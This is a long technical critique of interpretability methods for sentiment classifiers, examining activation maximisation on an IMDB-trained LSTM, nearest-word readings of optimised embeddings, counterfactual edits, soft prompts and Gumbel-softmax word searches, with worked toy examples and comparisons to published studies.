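Other researchers have tested how strongly IMDB classifiers rely on ratings. Their classifiers were transformers, a newer type of network that has largely replaced LSTMs for text, and were pretrained on large text collections before training on reviews.

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, looked for small changes to a review that reverse the classifier's prediction. Their classifier, built on the transformer RoBERTa, had a test accuracy of 95.9 per cent. For each review, their method finds the words with the largest gradients, blanks them out, and has a second network fill the gaps with text suited to the opposite label. It adjusts how much of the review it blanks out so as to change the prediction with as few altered words as possible. The method reversed the prediction for all 5,000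 test reviews, changing about 17 per cent of the words on average.

One of the reviews praises a film set in the Second World War for its characters, "outstanding" acting and comic moments, and ends with "7/10". Changing the rating to "4/10" alone made the classifier label the review negative. To see whether this was typical, Ross and colleagues took the 902 reviews for which changing at most 5 per cent of the text had reversed the classification, and looked for words that the method had removed or inserted more often than their frequency would suggest.

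| Change of verdict | Words most over-represented among removals | Words most over-represented among insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
| Positive to negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

Ratings are the words most often removed from positive reviews, but ordinary words of praise and blame top both lists of insertions. The 902 reviews aren't a fair sample, because they were chosen as the easiest to reverse, which favours reviews with a single decisive word. The second network also influences which words appear, since it generates all the replacements. Even so, each edit changed the classifier's prediction, which is a more direct test than closeness in an embedding space.

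Pezeshkpour and colleagues isolated the effect of ratings. They trained a classifier based on BERT, another transformer, on 5,000 IMDB reviews and tested it on 100 reviews that all contained a rating. When they deleted the rating, the verdict changed in 9 per cent of cases. When they replaced the rating with 10 minus its value, so that 1 became 9, it changed in 34 per cent. When they gave every positive review a 1 and every negative review a 10, it changed in 38 per cent. So the classifier usually reached the same verdict from the rest of the text, even when the rating was false, but a rating of 1 or 10 could outweigh everything else in the review.

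Ebert and colleagues also found that this reliance varies from review to review. They took 2,500 reviews that their BERT classifier had called negative, computed an attribution score for every word, and grouped together reviews with similar high-scoring words. In one of the five groups, almost all the top terms were numbers, and 98 per cent of the reviews contained a rating. But this group held only half of the 245 reviews with ratings. In most of the other reviews with ratings, at most one digit was among the five highest-scoring terms, which suggests that the classifier found enough evidence elsewhere. They found the same pattern in positive reviews for ratings between 7 and 10.

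These results make it plausible that an LSTM trained on the same reviews would also use ratings, but they don't show how strongly. Lopes's corpus search is the best available evidence on that question because it measured the LSTM's response to real tokens. But it covers only ratings that stand alone, while a rating in a real review comes after about 200 other words. Nobody seems to have changed the ratings in whole reviews and measured how an LSTM's output changes.

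The result also depends on how the model splits text into tokens. Lopes's vocabulary has "3/10" as a single token, while BERT's tokenizer splits it into "3", "/" and "10". A single-token search on a BERT classifier therefore could not have returned a whole rating, even if the classifier relied heavily on ratings.

### Was the gradient search cheaper?

Lopes recommends activation maximisation over corpus search because it needs less computation. Its gradient search took fewer than 1,000 iterations on average, whereas the corpus search had to run the network on all 25,000 tokens.

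He is right if we count operations. Each iteration needs a forward pass and a backward pass, which take about the same amount of computation when the weights are frozen. A run of 1,000 iterations is therefore equivalent to about 2,000 forward passes, or a twelfth of the corpus search. Comparing the result with all 25,000 embeddings adds little. But repeating the search from nine starting points, as Erhan and colleagues did for image units, raises the total to 18,000 passes and removes most of the advantage over the corpus search.

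Operation counts also don't show how much of the work can run in parallel. Each step of gradient ascent needs the previous step's result, so the 1,000 iterations must run one after another. The 25,000 tokens in the corpus search don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can handle thousands at once. In practice, the corpus search may well finish first.

Either way, the corpus search takes very little computation. IMDB reviews average about 230 tokens, according to Ross and colleagues, so measuring accuracy on 25,000 test reviews, as Lopes had to do to report his 84.64 per cent, takes nearly 6 million LSTM steps. The corpus search takes 25,000 steps, less than half a per cent of that.

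Corpus search also finds the best single word with certainty, and its result is already a word, so it needs no translation. It becomes much slower for phrases. The network has close to 900,000 weights, so reading one word takes about that many multiplications. On a processor that does 10 trillion multiplications a second, the arithmetic for all single words would take about 2 thousandths of a second. All two-word inputs would take about a minute if the program stored and reused the memory state after each first word. The roughly 1.6 × 10¹³ three-word inputs would take 16 days, and four-word inputs more than a thousand years. Real programs run well below a processor's full speed, so even three words would be impractical. Gradient search could therefore be useful for phrases of three words or more, but Lopes used it only on single words, where corpus search is better.

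### Gaps in the experiment

Lopes mentions an average number of iterations, so he evidently ran the search several times. Yet he presents only one vector and one list of neighbours and doesn't report whether the other runs also ended near ratings. The equations show that an LSTM's activation can level off over a large region, so different starting points may well lead to different neighbours.

The random start may account for much of the list. A plain gradient step moves the vector by η‖g‖ and raises the target by about η‖g‖², where g is the gradient and η the step size, so N steps that raise the target by R in total can't move the vector much further than √(ηNR). With Lopes's step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, a search on the probability, which can rise by at most 1, moves the vector by at most about 3.2. A search on the score that rises from 0 to 3.9 (the score for a probability of 0.98)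 moves it by at most about 6.2.

How much this matters depends on how large the embeddings' entries are, which Lopes doesn't give. If they range from −2 to 2, the random starting vector has a length of about 11.5. The optimised vector then has a cosine similarity with its starting point of at least 0.96 if the ascent maximised the probability, and at least 0.84 if it maximised the score. Its ten nearest words could therefore be mostly the neighbours of a random vector. The restriction is weaker if the entries are smaller. Listing the ten words nearest to the starting point as well would have shown which words the ascent had added.

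Lopes reports no results for the negative class either, although he notes that the same method would produce them. They would have been a good check on his reading, because if minimising the output had also produced a mix of good and bad ratings, the original list could not show what the network classifies as praise.

The thesis is also inconsistent about the embeddings. Lopes names Word2Vec when he describes the model, but his closing remarks say that the work used only GloVe vectors, which come from a different method based on counting how often words occur near each other. This matters for the main result because an optimised vector's neighbours depend on the embedding table. It also matters whether that table contained "3/10". Programs often start tokens that are missing from a pretrained table with random vectors, and in that case the contexts in which people write ratings could not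 explain why good and bad ones lie close together.

A small, informal demonstration in a public code repository covers both classes. Its programmers started from real sentences instead of random numbers. They turned each sentence into an embedding, passed it through a fully connected layer (one in which every output depends on every input), and adjusted the embedding to increase that layer's output. Their description of the procedure doesn't mention an LSTM, so the demonstration isn't evidence about one. For "I hate this", the words nearest the embedding were at first neutral, such as "this" and "even", but later included "bad" and "worse". For "I love this show", they changed to words like "great" and "unique". The programmers took this as a sign that the method works, since the network had classified both sentences correctly. But both runs increased the output of the same layer and led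 to opposite sentiments, so the difference must have come from the starting sentences. The programmers give only these two examples and no measurements.

### The review of *Toy Story 4*

Lopes also asked whether the optimised input could help explain a mistake. He took a second favourable review from Rotten Tomatoes, of *Toy Story 4*, which the network classified as negative with 84 per cent confidence. He first applied LIME, an attribution method that makes many altered copies of a text, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The words with the greatest weight were "Toy", "Story", "4" and "numbers". "Good" and "criminal", which a reader might expect to matter, had little effect.

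The optimised vector indicated a general preference for ratings, which doesn't explain why a film title should count against a film. The search that produced the vector started with an empty memory and did not use the review. Lopes had planned to repeat the maximisation with the highlighted words of each review replaced, but he reports results only for the empty memory.

Lopes then found that the network had rated more of the training reviews containing "Toy Story" positive than negative, which makes the error more puzzling. He also searched for two-word sequences that put the network in a state similar to the one after "Toy Story". The closest were "In 1988", "In an" and "Awful Movie", all from reviews that the network rated strongly negative. He found this comparison of little use because it ignored what the words mean and returned only examples of positive or negative reviews. Most of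 the matches were also the opening words of reviews, which he suggests was because he had computed the state after "Toy Story" with no text before it.

His own main finding suggests an explanation he doesn't discuss, which is that the LSTM may have treated the "4" in the film's title partly as a low score. In this dataset, 4 out of 10 is a negative rating. In experiments by Ross and colleagues, the bare token "4" was among the words that their method most disproportionately removed to make a review positive and inserted to make one negative. The dataset dates from 2011 and the film from 2019, so the network could not have learned from the training reviews that "4" belongs to this title.

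This can't be the whole explanation, since LIME also gave weight to "Toy" and "Story", and an LSTM may not respond to words in the same way as RoBERTa. But one could easily test the idea on the trained network by replacing only "4" in the review with "8" or "four" and measuring how much the probability of "positive" rises.

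## Can the optimised vector be read as a word?

Lopes interpreted his optimised vector by listing the ten vocabulary words closest to it, which included "3/10" along with better ratings. This assumes that a classifier responds similarly to neighbouring vectors. That can be false even when the nearest word is close to the optimised vector, and often it isn't close.

### Three measures of closeness

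Let v be the optimised vector and w the embedding of a word. Researchers compare them in one of three ways.

- Cosine similarity, v · w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖), compares only the directions of the vectors and leaves out their lengths.
- Euclidean distance, ‖v − w‖, depends on direction and length, but a gap of 1 counts the same in every dimension, whether or not that dimension affects the classifier.
- The dot product, v · w, is the cosine multiplied by both lengths, so it favours words with long vectors.

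The three measures would rank the words identically if all word embeddings had the same length, but can rank them differently otherwise. Plain gradient ascent can make v very long, in which case Euclidean distance gives nearly the same ranking as the dot product.

None of the measures uses the classifier's weights. To see the effect, suppose a classifier has two-number embeddings and its score is the second number. The first number indicates whether a word is a film rating and doesn't affect the score. A search that starts at (3, 0) can change only the second number, so it might stop at (3, 1.5).

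| Word | Embedding | Cosine | Distance | Dot product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8/10" | (3, 0.5) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 9.75 | 0.5 |
| "3/10" | (3, −0.5) | 0.81 | 2.00 | 8.25 | −0.5 |
| "great" | (0.2, 1) | 0.61 | 2.84 | 2.10 | 1.0 |

All three measures put "3/10" ahead of "great", although "3/10" lowers the score and "great" raises it more than any other word. Lopes attributes the bad ratings in his list to cosine similarity ignoring length. But in this example the two ratings' vectors are the same length, and switching to Euclidean distance changes nothing. The dot product can do even worse, since a fourth word at (9, −1) would come first with a dot product of 25.5, despite having the lowest score.

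The mistake comes from the first number, which is left over from the starting point. If the search had started at (0, 0) and stopped at (0, 1.5), the cosines would have been 0.98 for "great", 0.16 for "8/10" and −0.16 for "3/10", which is the right order. A length penalty would have much the same effect. Cosine could still mislead, because a weak word at (0.02, 0.1) would tie with "great" despite having a tenth of its score. The dot product would rank every word correctly here, but only because this classifier's score, unlike an LSTM's, is a linear function of the embedding.

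### Why good and bad ratings are neighbours

The toy embeddings place "8/10" and "3/10" close together by design, and methods that learn from context, such as Word2Vec, tend to do the same. Reviewers write "I gave it 8/10" and "I gave it 3/10", or "the acting was good" and "the acting was bad", so opposites appear in the same contexts, and context alone provides little information to separate them.

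Some contexts do differ, since "waste of time" appears more often near a bad rating, but these may be a minority. Suppose "8/10" and "3/10" each occur nine times in the same neutral contexts, but "8/10" also occurs three times next to praise and "3/10" three times next to complaints. Counting neutral, praise and complaint contexts in that order gives the vectors (9, 3, 0) and (9, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity is 81/90, or 0.9, even though a quarter of the two words' contexts have opposite sentiment. "Great" mostly occurs in other positions, such as before a noun, so it ends up further from "8/10" than "3/10" does. Real embeddings condense far more detailed statistics, but shared topic and grammar can outweigh opposite sentiment in them too.

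In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM on IMDB reviews. They looked for the neighbouring word whose direction would most increase the classifier's error, and for "better" in a positive sentence they found "worse". During training they considered only the ten words nearest to each word, so if they kept that limit for this example, "worse" was among the ten nearest to "better".

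A classifier can still score neighbouring opposites such as "good" and "bad" very differently, and training may also adjust the embeddings, which would tend to push these words apart. If the embeddings are frozen, opposites that appear in similar contexts stay close together, so an optimised vector's nearest neighbours indicate its topic more reliably than its sentiment.

### How close would a random vector come?

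In the image-caption network that Poerner and colleagues studied, the average cosine between an optimised embedding and the nearest real word was 0.24, or an angle of about 76 degrees. Whether that is close depends on the dimension of the embedding space, so the cosine needs to be compared with a baseline.

A natural one is the closest word to a direction chosen at random. In d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. The largest of V independent draws lies roughly √(2 ln V) standard deviations above the average, so the nearest of V words should have a cosine of about

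√(2 ln(V) / d)

This gives 0.45 for the 25,000 words and 100 dimensions that Lopes used, and 0.16 for BERT, which has 30,522 vocabulary items and 768 dimensions. Both values are slightly too high, and a more exact calculation gives about 0.39 and 0.15.

In Lopes's space, a nearest word with a cosine of 0.39 would therefore be no closer than chance, and even the tenth nearest word to a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.33. Poerner's network had 1,024 dimensions, where the formula gives 0.13 for a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 0.16 for a million. Reaching 0.24 would take about 6 trillion words. By this standard, the optimised embeddings were closer to real words than random directions would be, but not close enough to be useful, since the nearest words activated the targets less than phrases from a simple corpus search did.

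The calculation assumes that word vectors are independent and spread evenly over all directions, but real ones are not. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) reports the cosine similarity between "sofa" and the rest of BERT's vocabulary. It is 0.67 for "couch", 0.33 for "pillows" and 0.15 for "unit", and about half of all words fall between 0.1 and 0.2. If the directions were even, only about 0.3 per cent would. Most of BERT's word vectors therefore seem to share a common component. They also form clusters, and about 7,000 items, mainly non-English symbols and unused entries, lie in two separate clouds.

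Clusters make little difference to the baseline, because it depends on the number of words only through the logarithm. With a tenth as many independent words, the estimate for BERT falls from 0.16 to 0.14. The component common to the word vectors matters more, because an optimised vector that points partly along it is moderately close to thousands of words at once, while one that points away from it is close to none. The 0.24 in Poerner's network might partly reflect the optimised vector's direction relative to this component.

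A better baseline would be to draw a thousand random vectors by the same rule as the search's starting vectors and find the nearest word to each in the embedding table. One could then count how often the cosine between a random vector and its nearest word is at least as high as the cosine for the optimised vector. For Lopes's classifier this would take seconds, because it doesn't require running the network.

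### What happened with BERT's neurons

Baeumel and colleagues made the largest test of nearest-word reading. They used BERT pretrained on general text, with no further training on sentiment. They sampled 77 neurons from each of its 12 layers, 924 in total, and optimised a one-word input for each neuron, placed between the fixed markers that open and close every BERT input. The input's embedding was a weighted sum of all the embeddings in the vocabulary. They optimised the weights, which could take any value, positive or negative, and applied no length penalty. Each run took 5,000 steps, with a step size of 100 because smaller steps didn't converge.

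They also fed BERT every vocabulary item and recorded which one activated each neuron most. The optimised vectors reached an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best real words. The optimised vectors were only about 1.3 times as long as those words' embeddings, so length alone is unlikely to explain the 33-fold difference.

The average cosine between an optimised vector and its nearest word was 0.124. This is below the 0.15 expected for a random direction, and below the 0.14 the formula gives with a tenth as many independent words. In the last layer the average was 0.159, about what chance would give. The nearest words also mostly look random, such as "triple", "slightest" and "serie" for one neuron in the first layer.

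For a neuron in the last layer, however, the nearest words were "contradictory", "cerambycidae" (a family of beetles) and "conflicting". Calling this a neuron for contradiction would mean ignoring "cerambycidae", and the other two words are weak evidence for that reading. They have similar embeddings, so a vector that happens to lie near one will often lie near the other. Among 924 neurons, some lists will also look meaningful by chance.

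For 99.7 per cent of the 924 neurons, the word nearest to the optimised vector was not the word that activated the neuron most. This is the strongest evidence against reading the vector as its nearest word, and it doesn't depend on any baseline. The nearest word and the most activating word matched for about three neurons. Chance would produce about 0.03 matches, so the nearest word carries some information, but not enough to identify the word a neuron responds to.

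#### Does the gap count against words?

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that optimised vectors, rather than words, are faithful interpretations of single neurons, because the best word produces only 3 per cent of the activation that an optimised vector can.

One objection is that BERT never receives such vectors when it processes text. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model is trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, so it learns nothing about the space between them and may behave erratically there. An activation of 42.5 in that space is therefore weak evidence of what the neuron does in a sentence. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may be adversarial inputs from an uninterpretable region, and they suggest penalties to pull the search towards real words.

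The answer depends on what one wants to explain. The optimised vector is a property of the network as a mathematical function, and a word that reaches 3 per cent of the maximum is a poor summary of that function. But the maximum is outside the range that matters for explaining how the classifier treats reviews. A neuron that rises to 1.28 for one word and stays near zero for the others might be a very good detector of that word. Deciding whether it is would require looking at the whole ranking of words, not just comparing the two maxima.

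The size of the gap also doesn't carry over to an LSTM. Baeumel and colleagues measured BERT's activations before the normalisation that rescales them, so those activations have no fixed upper limit. A first-layer LSTM unit can't exceed 0.762 after one word. If a real word brings it to 0.5, an optimised vector can raise it at most about 50% higher. The mismatch between the nearest word and the most activating word could be just as common in an LSTM, because it doesn't require such a large gap.

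#### Groups of neurons

Next, Baeumel and colleagues tested whether maximising the activation of larger groups of neurons would recover words. They fed each of 100 words to BERT and picked the k neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's highest activation for any word. Then they maximised the group's average activation and checked whether the search returned to the original word.

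| Neurons in the group | Original word is the nearest | Average cosine with the original word | Optimised activation ÷ word's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.008 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 48% | 0.085 | 2.8 |
| 250 | 67% | 0.207 | 1.9 |
| 450 | 65% | 0.266 | 1.7 |

With 250 neurons chosen for "crowd", the nearest words were "crowd" (0.38), "crowds" (0.23), "audience" (0.23) and "audiences" (0.19). Picking neurons by absolute activation worked less well but still recovered 53 per cent of the words with groups of 450 neurons.

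Baeumel and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode words in clusters of 250 to 450 neurons. Their experiment is only weak evidence for this, because they chose each group of neurons by feeding in the word they hoped to recover, which they acknowledge is circular. You can infer a lot about a word's embedding from which 250 neurons it activates most, so a search that maximises them can recover the word even if no cluster stores it. When the search failed to recover a word, they supposed that the group did not encode it, but by that reasoning no failure could count as evidence against the method.

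The experiment shows that gradient ascent on embeddings can produce a vector whose nearest word is the right one, even at a cosine similarity of about 0.2, when the target contains enough information to identify that word. A single LSTM unit probably doesn't contain enough. A sentiment classifier's output score combines hundreds of units, but that combination is trained to separate praise from blame rather than to identify any particular word.

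### Directions towards words

Sato and colleagues interpreted the direction in which an embedding moves, which avoided the problem of interpreting its position. They were working on adversarial training, which shifts the word embeddings of each training review slightly to increase the classifier's error, then trains the classifier to label the shifted review correctly. The shift usually follows the gradient, whether or not that points towards a real word. They allowed only shifts that combine directions towards real words.

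For a word with embedding w, let d_k be the vector of length 1 that points from w towards word k. The permitted shift is

r = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …

with each weight α_k proportional to the slope of the error in the direction d_k. A large weight means that a small step towards word k would quickly raise the error, so one can read the shift as a proposal to replace the original word with word k.

This reading gives sensible answers for the toy vocabulary when the aim is to raise the score. From "3/10", the slope is 1 towards "8/10" and 0.47 towards "great", so "8/10" is the preferred replacement. The vectors for the two ratings have the same first number, which cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The closeness of opposites spoiled the nearest-word reading but helps here, because subtracting the vectors of two similar words leaves mostly what distinguishes them.

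In the IMDB classifier, the unrestricted shifts made no sense as words. The closest match for one was replacing the end-of-text marker with "Analyze". The restricted shifts were easier to read, and one went from "better" to "worse". This is partly by construction, since any of the ten neighbours of "better" would probably look like a reasonable substitute. But Sato and colleagues also tried some of the replacements in real text, and some changed the verdict. Changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" turned the verdict on a scathing review from negative to positive, which readers would not expect from the meaning of the words.

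They also compared the classifier's error on the 25,000 IMDB test reviews after training with different shifts.

| Shift during training | Test error |
|---|---|
| None | 7.05% |
| Towards words picked at random from the ten nearest | 6.69% |
| Towards the single best word | 6.64% |
| Unrestricted | 6.12% |
| Weighted mixture of directions to the ten nearest words | 6.08% |

The restriction had almost no effect on accuracy, as the difference between 6.12 and 6.08 per cent is ten reviews. In the single-word rows, moving towards the best word helped hardly more than moving towards random neighbours. Most of the benefit came from the mixture, which suggests that naming a shift after its largest component leaves out much of what made it effective. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (Barham and Feizi, 2019) later used a similar restriction and also dropped the smallest shifts, so that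 only a few words per text change.

All these shifts are small steps from a real word in a real review. A vector optimised for hundreds of steps from a random start has no original word to compare it with. One could instead start the ascent from a real word and interpret the first step in the same way, but this would answer the different question of which replacement would raise the classifier's score at that point in the text.

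### Learned prompts for language models

Since about 2021, researchers have met the same problem in language models. Instead of writing an instruction, they place a few free vectors in front of the input text and adjust them by gradient descent until the frozen model performs a task well. Like the optimised vectors, these continuous or soft prompts need not correspond to any word, but they have to work across a whole dataset of real texts, and the models are transformers.

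Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how far a vector's nearest words constrain what it does. They trained prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks, two of them on the sentiment of film reviews, and penalised each prompt for its distance from one of 62 texts unrelated to the task, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. On the two-class film reviews, accuracy fell only from 92.4 to 91.9 per cent, while the prompts' nearest words matched the irrelevant text with an average overlap score of 98 out of 100. Prompts whose nearest words described the real task did no better than those whose nearest words matched irrelevant text.

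Part of their explanation is that each word is the nearest neighbour of a region of the embedding space containing infinitely many vectors, and a deep network can respond very differently to vectors within one region. They expect the same difficulty when someone uses gradients to find an input that makes a model give a chosen answer, a method close to activation maximisation.

Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for misleading prompts, so they show that such prompts exist but not that ordinary training produces them. The effect was also weaker for short prompts. With only four vectors, they could not match the irrelevant text closely without losing accuracy, and Lopes optimised just one. Where the match was imperfect, the word that differed sometimes related to the task. In a prompt for rating films, for example, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and the version with "terrible"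 was more accurate. The words that change during optimisation may therefore deserve more attention than the complete list.

Patel and colleagues describe the nearest words of ordinary soft prompts as "inscrutable gibberish" and say that replacing the vectors with those words loses all the gain. They separate two requirements, neither of which guarantees the other. A reading is faithful if the words have the same effect on the model as the vectors, and scrutable if a person can understand it. In one experiment, they searched over real words for a prompt that would help a small model classify film reviews, and found "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", which gave 81 per cent accuracy. Those words are faithful because they are the actual input, but a person can't tell from them why the prompt works.

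More favourable evidence comes from *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which applies soft prompts to a model that finds objects in images. It reports that replacing each learned vector with its nearest text token or image patch (the vector for a small piece of an image) keeps most of the improvement. This is puzzling for text tokens, because training started from the embedding of a blank space and the nearest text tokens afterwards were still close to that starting point. Replacing the vectors with those tokens ought to undo the training, so much of the retained improvement may come from the image patches. In one experiment, the researchers removed the object's name from the query, and the nearest patches then showed the object. A vector whose nearest words are meaningless can therefore still have meaningful neighbours among image patches.

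The information in a soft prompt can also be recovered without looking at neighbours. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) trained a language model to translate soft prompts into text, using thousands of prompts paired with task descriptions. For classification tasks it had not seen, the model named 80 per cent of the correct labels on average. When used as instructions, its descriptions kept about 32 per cent of the soft prompts' performance across the tests. This is modest, but it shows that a vector may contain recoverable meaning that its nearest words don't reveal. A similar translator for an LSTM's hidden units would be harder to train because hidden units, unlike soft prompts, don't come with known tasks to describe.

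## Can the search be made to produce real words?

Researchers have tried two ways to keep gradient ascent from ending outside the vocabulary. Some search over mixtures of real words and gradually force each mixture towards a single word. Others use real words throughout and use the gradient only to suggest replacements. As Baeumel and colleagues object, real words reach lower activations than free vectors, but unlike free vectors, they can occur in a classifier's input.

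### A weight for every word

One can write the lookup of word embeddings as a matrix multiplication:

E = XM

M is the embedding table. X has a row for each position in the input and a column for each vocabulary word. For real text, each row of X has a 1 in the column of the word at that position and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying X by M copies that word's embedding into E. Poerner and colleagues kept M fixed and ran gradient ascent on X, trying three versions that differ in which numbers X may contain.

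In the loosest version, the entries of X can be any numbers. Take one position, and write x_v for the weight of word v, m_v for its embedding, e for the weighted sum of all the embeddings, and g for the gradient of the target with respect to e. The chain rule gives

∂a/∂x_v = m_v · g

so at each step every word whose embedding points along the gradient gains weight and every word that points against it loses weight. Nothing stops the weights from becoming very large or negative. The vector e is also as free as before, because 25,000 embeddings of 100 numbers each will normally span the whole space, and a weighted sum of them can equal any vector. Baeumel and colleagues used weights of this kind in BERT, which helps to explain how their vectors ended up so far from any word.

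The next version passes the weights through a softmax,

q_v = exp(x_v) / Σ_u exp(x_u)

which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Now e is a weighted average of real embeddings, so it can't run off to infinity. If the target were a linear function of the embedding, this would be enough, because a linear function over a set of averages always has its highest value at one of the items being averaged, which here is a real word. An LSTM isn't linear, and an even blend of "great" and "8/10" might activate a unit more than either word does. The search would then end on the blend, and the word with the largest weight in it might activate the unit only weakly.

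Gumbel-softmax adds random noise and a temperature τ:

p_v = exp((log q_v + ε_v)/τ) / Σ_u exp((log q_u + ε_u)/τ)

Each ε_v is −log(−log u_v), where u_v is a random number between 0 and 1. With this noise, the word with the largest total log q_v + ε_v is a random draw from the vocabulary in which word v has probability q_v. Dividing the totals by a small τ magnifies their differences, so that one word has nearly all the weight.

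The toy vocabulary from the discussion of nearest words shows the effect. Its embeddings are (0.2, 1) for "great", (3, 0.5) for "8/10" and (3, −0.5) for "3/10". Suppose the search has reached softmax weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for these words, and the noise for this step is −0.3, 0.8 and 0.1.

| Temperature τ | "great" | "8/10" | "3/10" | Vector fed to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 | (2.08, 0.37) |
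| 1 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.18 | (2.18, 0.47) |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.08 | (2.39, 0.53) |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.00002 | (2.99, 0.50) |

At a temperature of 5, the network receives a nearly even blend of the three words, and at 0.1 it receives "8/10" almost exactly. Without the noise, "great" would have the largest weight at every temperature. New noise is drawn at each step, so "great" has the largest weight about half the time, "8/10" 30 per cent of the time and "3/10" 20 per cent. The search therefore keeps trying words other than the most probable one. The temperature starts high and falls slowly, so the search can compare many words at first and has to settle on one later.

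Differentiating this formula gives the slope for a single word's weight:

∂a/∂x_v = (1/τ) · p_v · (m_v − e) · g

The product (m_v − e) · g estimates how much the target would rise if word v replaced the whole blend. But the slope also contains the factor p_v, so it is close to zero for a word that has lost nearly all its weight, however good a replacement that word would be. At τ = 0.1 in the table, the slope for "3/10" would be about 60,000 times smaller than the slope for "8/10" if both had the same estimated benefit.

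### Five methods on an image-caption network

Poerner and colleagues compared the three versions with corpus search and with plain embedding optimisation, taking the nearest word at each position for the latter. They trained their network on 566,435 captions of photographs. It has two GRUs that share one embedding table, one predicting the next word of the caption and the other predicting visual features of the photograph. They picked 160 output neurons at random and searched for the five-word phrase that activated each one most. Every method had to produce real words, and they fed these words back into the network to measure the activation.

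Only Gumbel-softmax beat corpus search. In paired t-tests comparing the two, the t-values for output neurons were −23.5 in the visual GRU and −33.6 in the language GRU. For groups of hidden units, they were −14.1 and −21.7. The values are negative because corpus search scored lower. If each test on output neurons covered 160 of them, a t-value of −23.5 means that the average gain from Gumbel-softmax was about 1.9 times the standard deviation of the gains, so nearly every neuron must have gained.

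| Neuron | Best phrase in the captions | Activation | Gumbel-softmax phrase | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual, no. 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | 48.44 | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 64.46 |
| Visual, no. 1006 | goalie outfit throwing a ball | 65.00 | footplate goalie pitchers racecourse bat | 75.30 |
| Language, "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an | 13.28 | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 17.54 |
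| Language, "race" | finish line at a horse | 9.45 | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.32 |
| Language, "left" | a giraffe looks to its | 10.64 | fest stares stares to their | 13.22 |

The misspellings come from the network's vocabulary. In the paper's seven printed examples, the gain over corpus search is between 16 and 43 per cent.

A search outside the corpus can combine features that rarely appear together in the captions. For the "race" neuron, the target is the score for "race" as the next word. The best phrase in the captions mentions only a horse, but the optimised phrase combines horses and motorcycles. A caption rarely contains both, so a corpus search that keeps only the top phrase can miss half of what raises the score. Looking further down the list of captions might have revealed the motorcycles too.

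Poerner and colleagues also infer that the visual GRU seems to ignore function words such as "a", "to" and "under", because its optimised phrases rarely contain them. The best captions for both GRUs do contain them, as almost any caption would. For the language GRU, some optimised phrases end in a correct construction, such as "under an" before "umbrella", which suggests that it has learned some syntax. The evidence for syntax is stronger than the evidence that the visual GRU ignores function words, because the search could have put any word in the last position and it produced the grammatical one. The visual phrases could lack function words even if those words have some effect, because the search has only five positions to fill and will leave out any word that raises the activation less than another food word would. Adding and removing "a" in real captions would test directly whether the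 visual GRU ignores it.

### Why the same method often failed on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler, in *What does BERT dream of?*, applied Gumbel-softmax to BERT. They made the task easier by starting from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated the chosen neuron. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570 while the sentence turned into gibberish, but they could not consistently get back even to the starting activation. Changing a single word worked more often than changing a whole sentence. The search failed completely when it could also change BERT's opening and closing markers. They give no success rates, so it is hard to tell how badly the method performed.

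Their diagnosis of the failures is more useful. In one run they let the search change a single word, and separately tried every vocabulary item in the same position. "Hands" activated the neuron most. In the search, however, "hands" had a very low weight while the temperature was still falling, and the search ended up choosing between the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much. "Hands" could not recover because, by the slope formula above, its slope was proportional to its weight and was therefore almost zero by the time the blend began to break up. The fragments must have gained their weight from what they contributed to a blend, which is a poor guide to how strongly each would activate the neuron alone.

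Bäuerle and Wexler found a different obstacle with a neuron that responded strongly to "for". They measured the activation produced by the words whose embeddings lie closest to "for", and none was among the thirty words that activated the neuron most. A gradient search approaches a word through the space around it, so if the activation is high only in a small region around "for", the gradient outside that region doesn't lead the search there.

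Both problems could occur in an LSTM. The early loss of good words depends on the method, not the network. Isolated peaks are probably less common in an LSTM's first layer, because a single word affects a unit there only through three weighted sums. These sums can differ greatly between close neighbours only if the weight rows have large norms. In BERT, by contrast, a word passes through many layers before it reaches most neurons.

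Bäuerle and Wexler also used the method to reconstruct a sentence. They saved a whole layer's activations for that sentence, started from a random sentence of the same length, and searched for words that reproduced the activations. This worked comparatively well, especially for early layers. In some later layers the search replaced "duties" with "interests" and "sites" with "venues", and it soon replaced connecting words such as "for" and "and" with apparently random ones. The method can therefore find real words in BERT when the target contains enough information to guide it. Baeumel and colleagues later got a similar result with groups of several hundred neurons, and both studies found single neurons harder to target.

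### Replacing one real word at a time

The alternative is never to leave the vocabulary. The search starts with a phrase of real words, and the gradient serves only to estimate what would happen if one of them changed. If the current word has embedding w and the target has gradient g at that position, then replacing w with another word w′ changes the target by approximately

(w′ − w) · g

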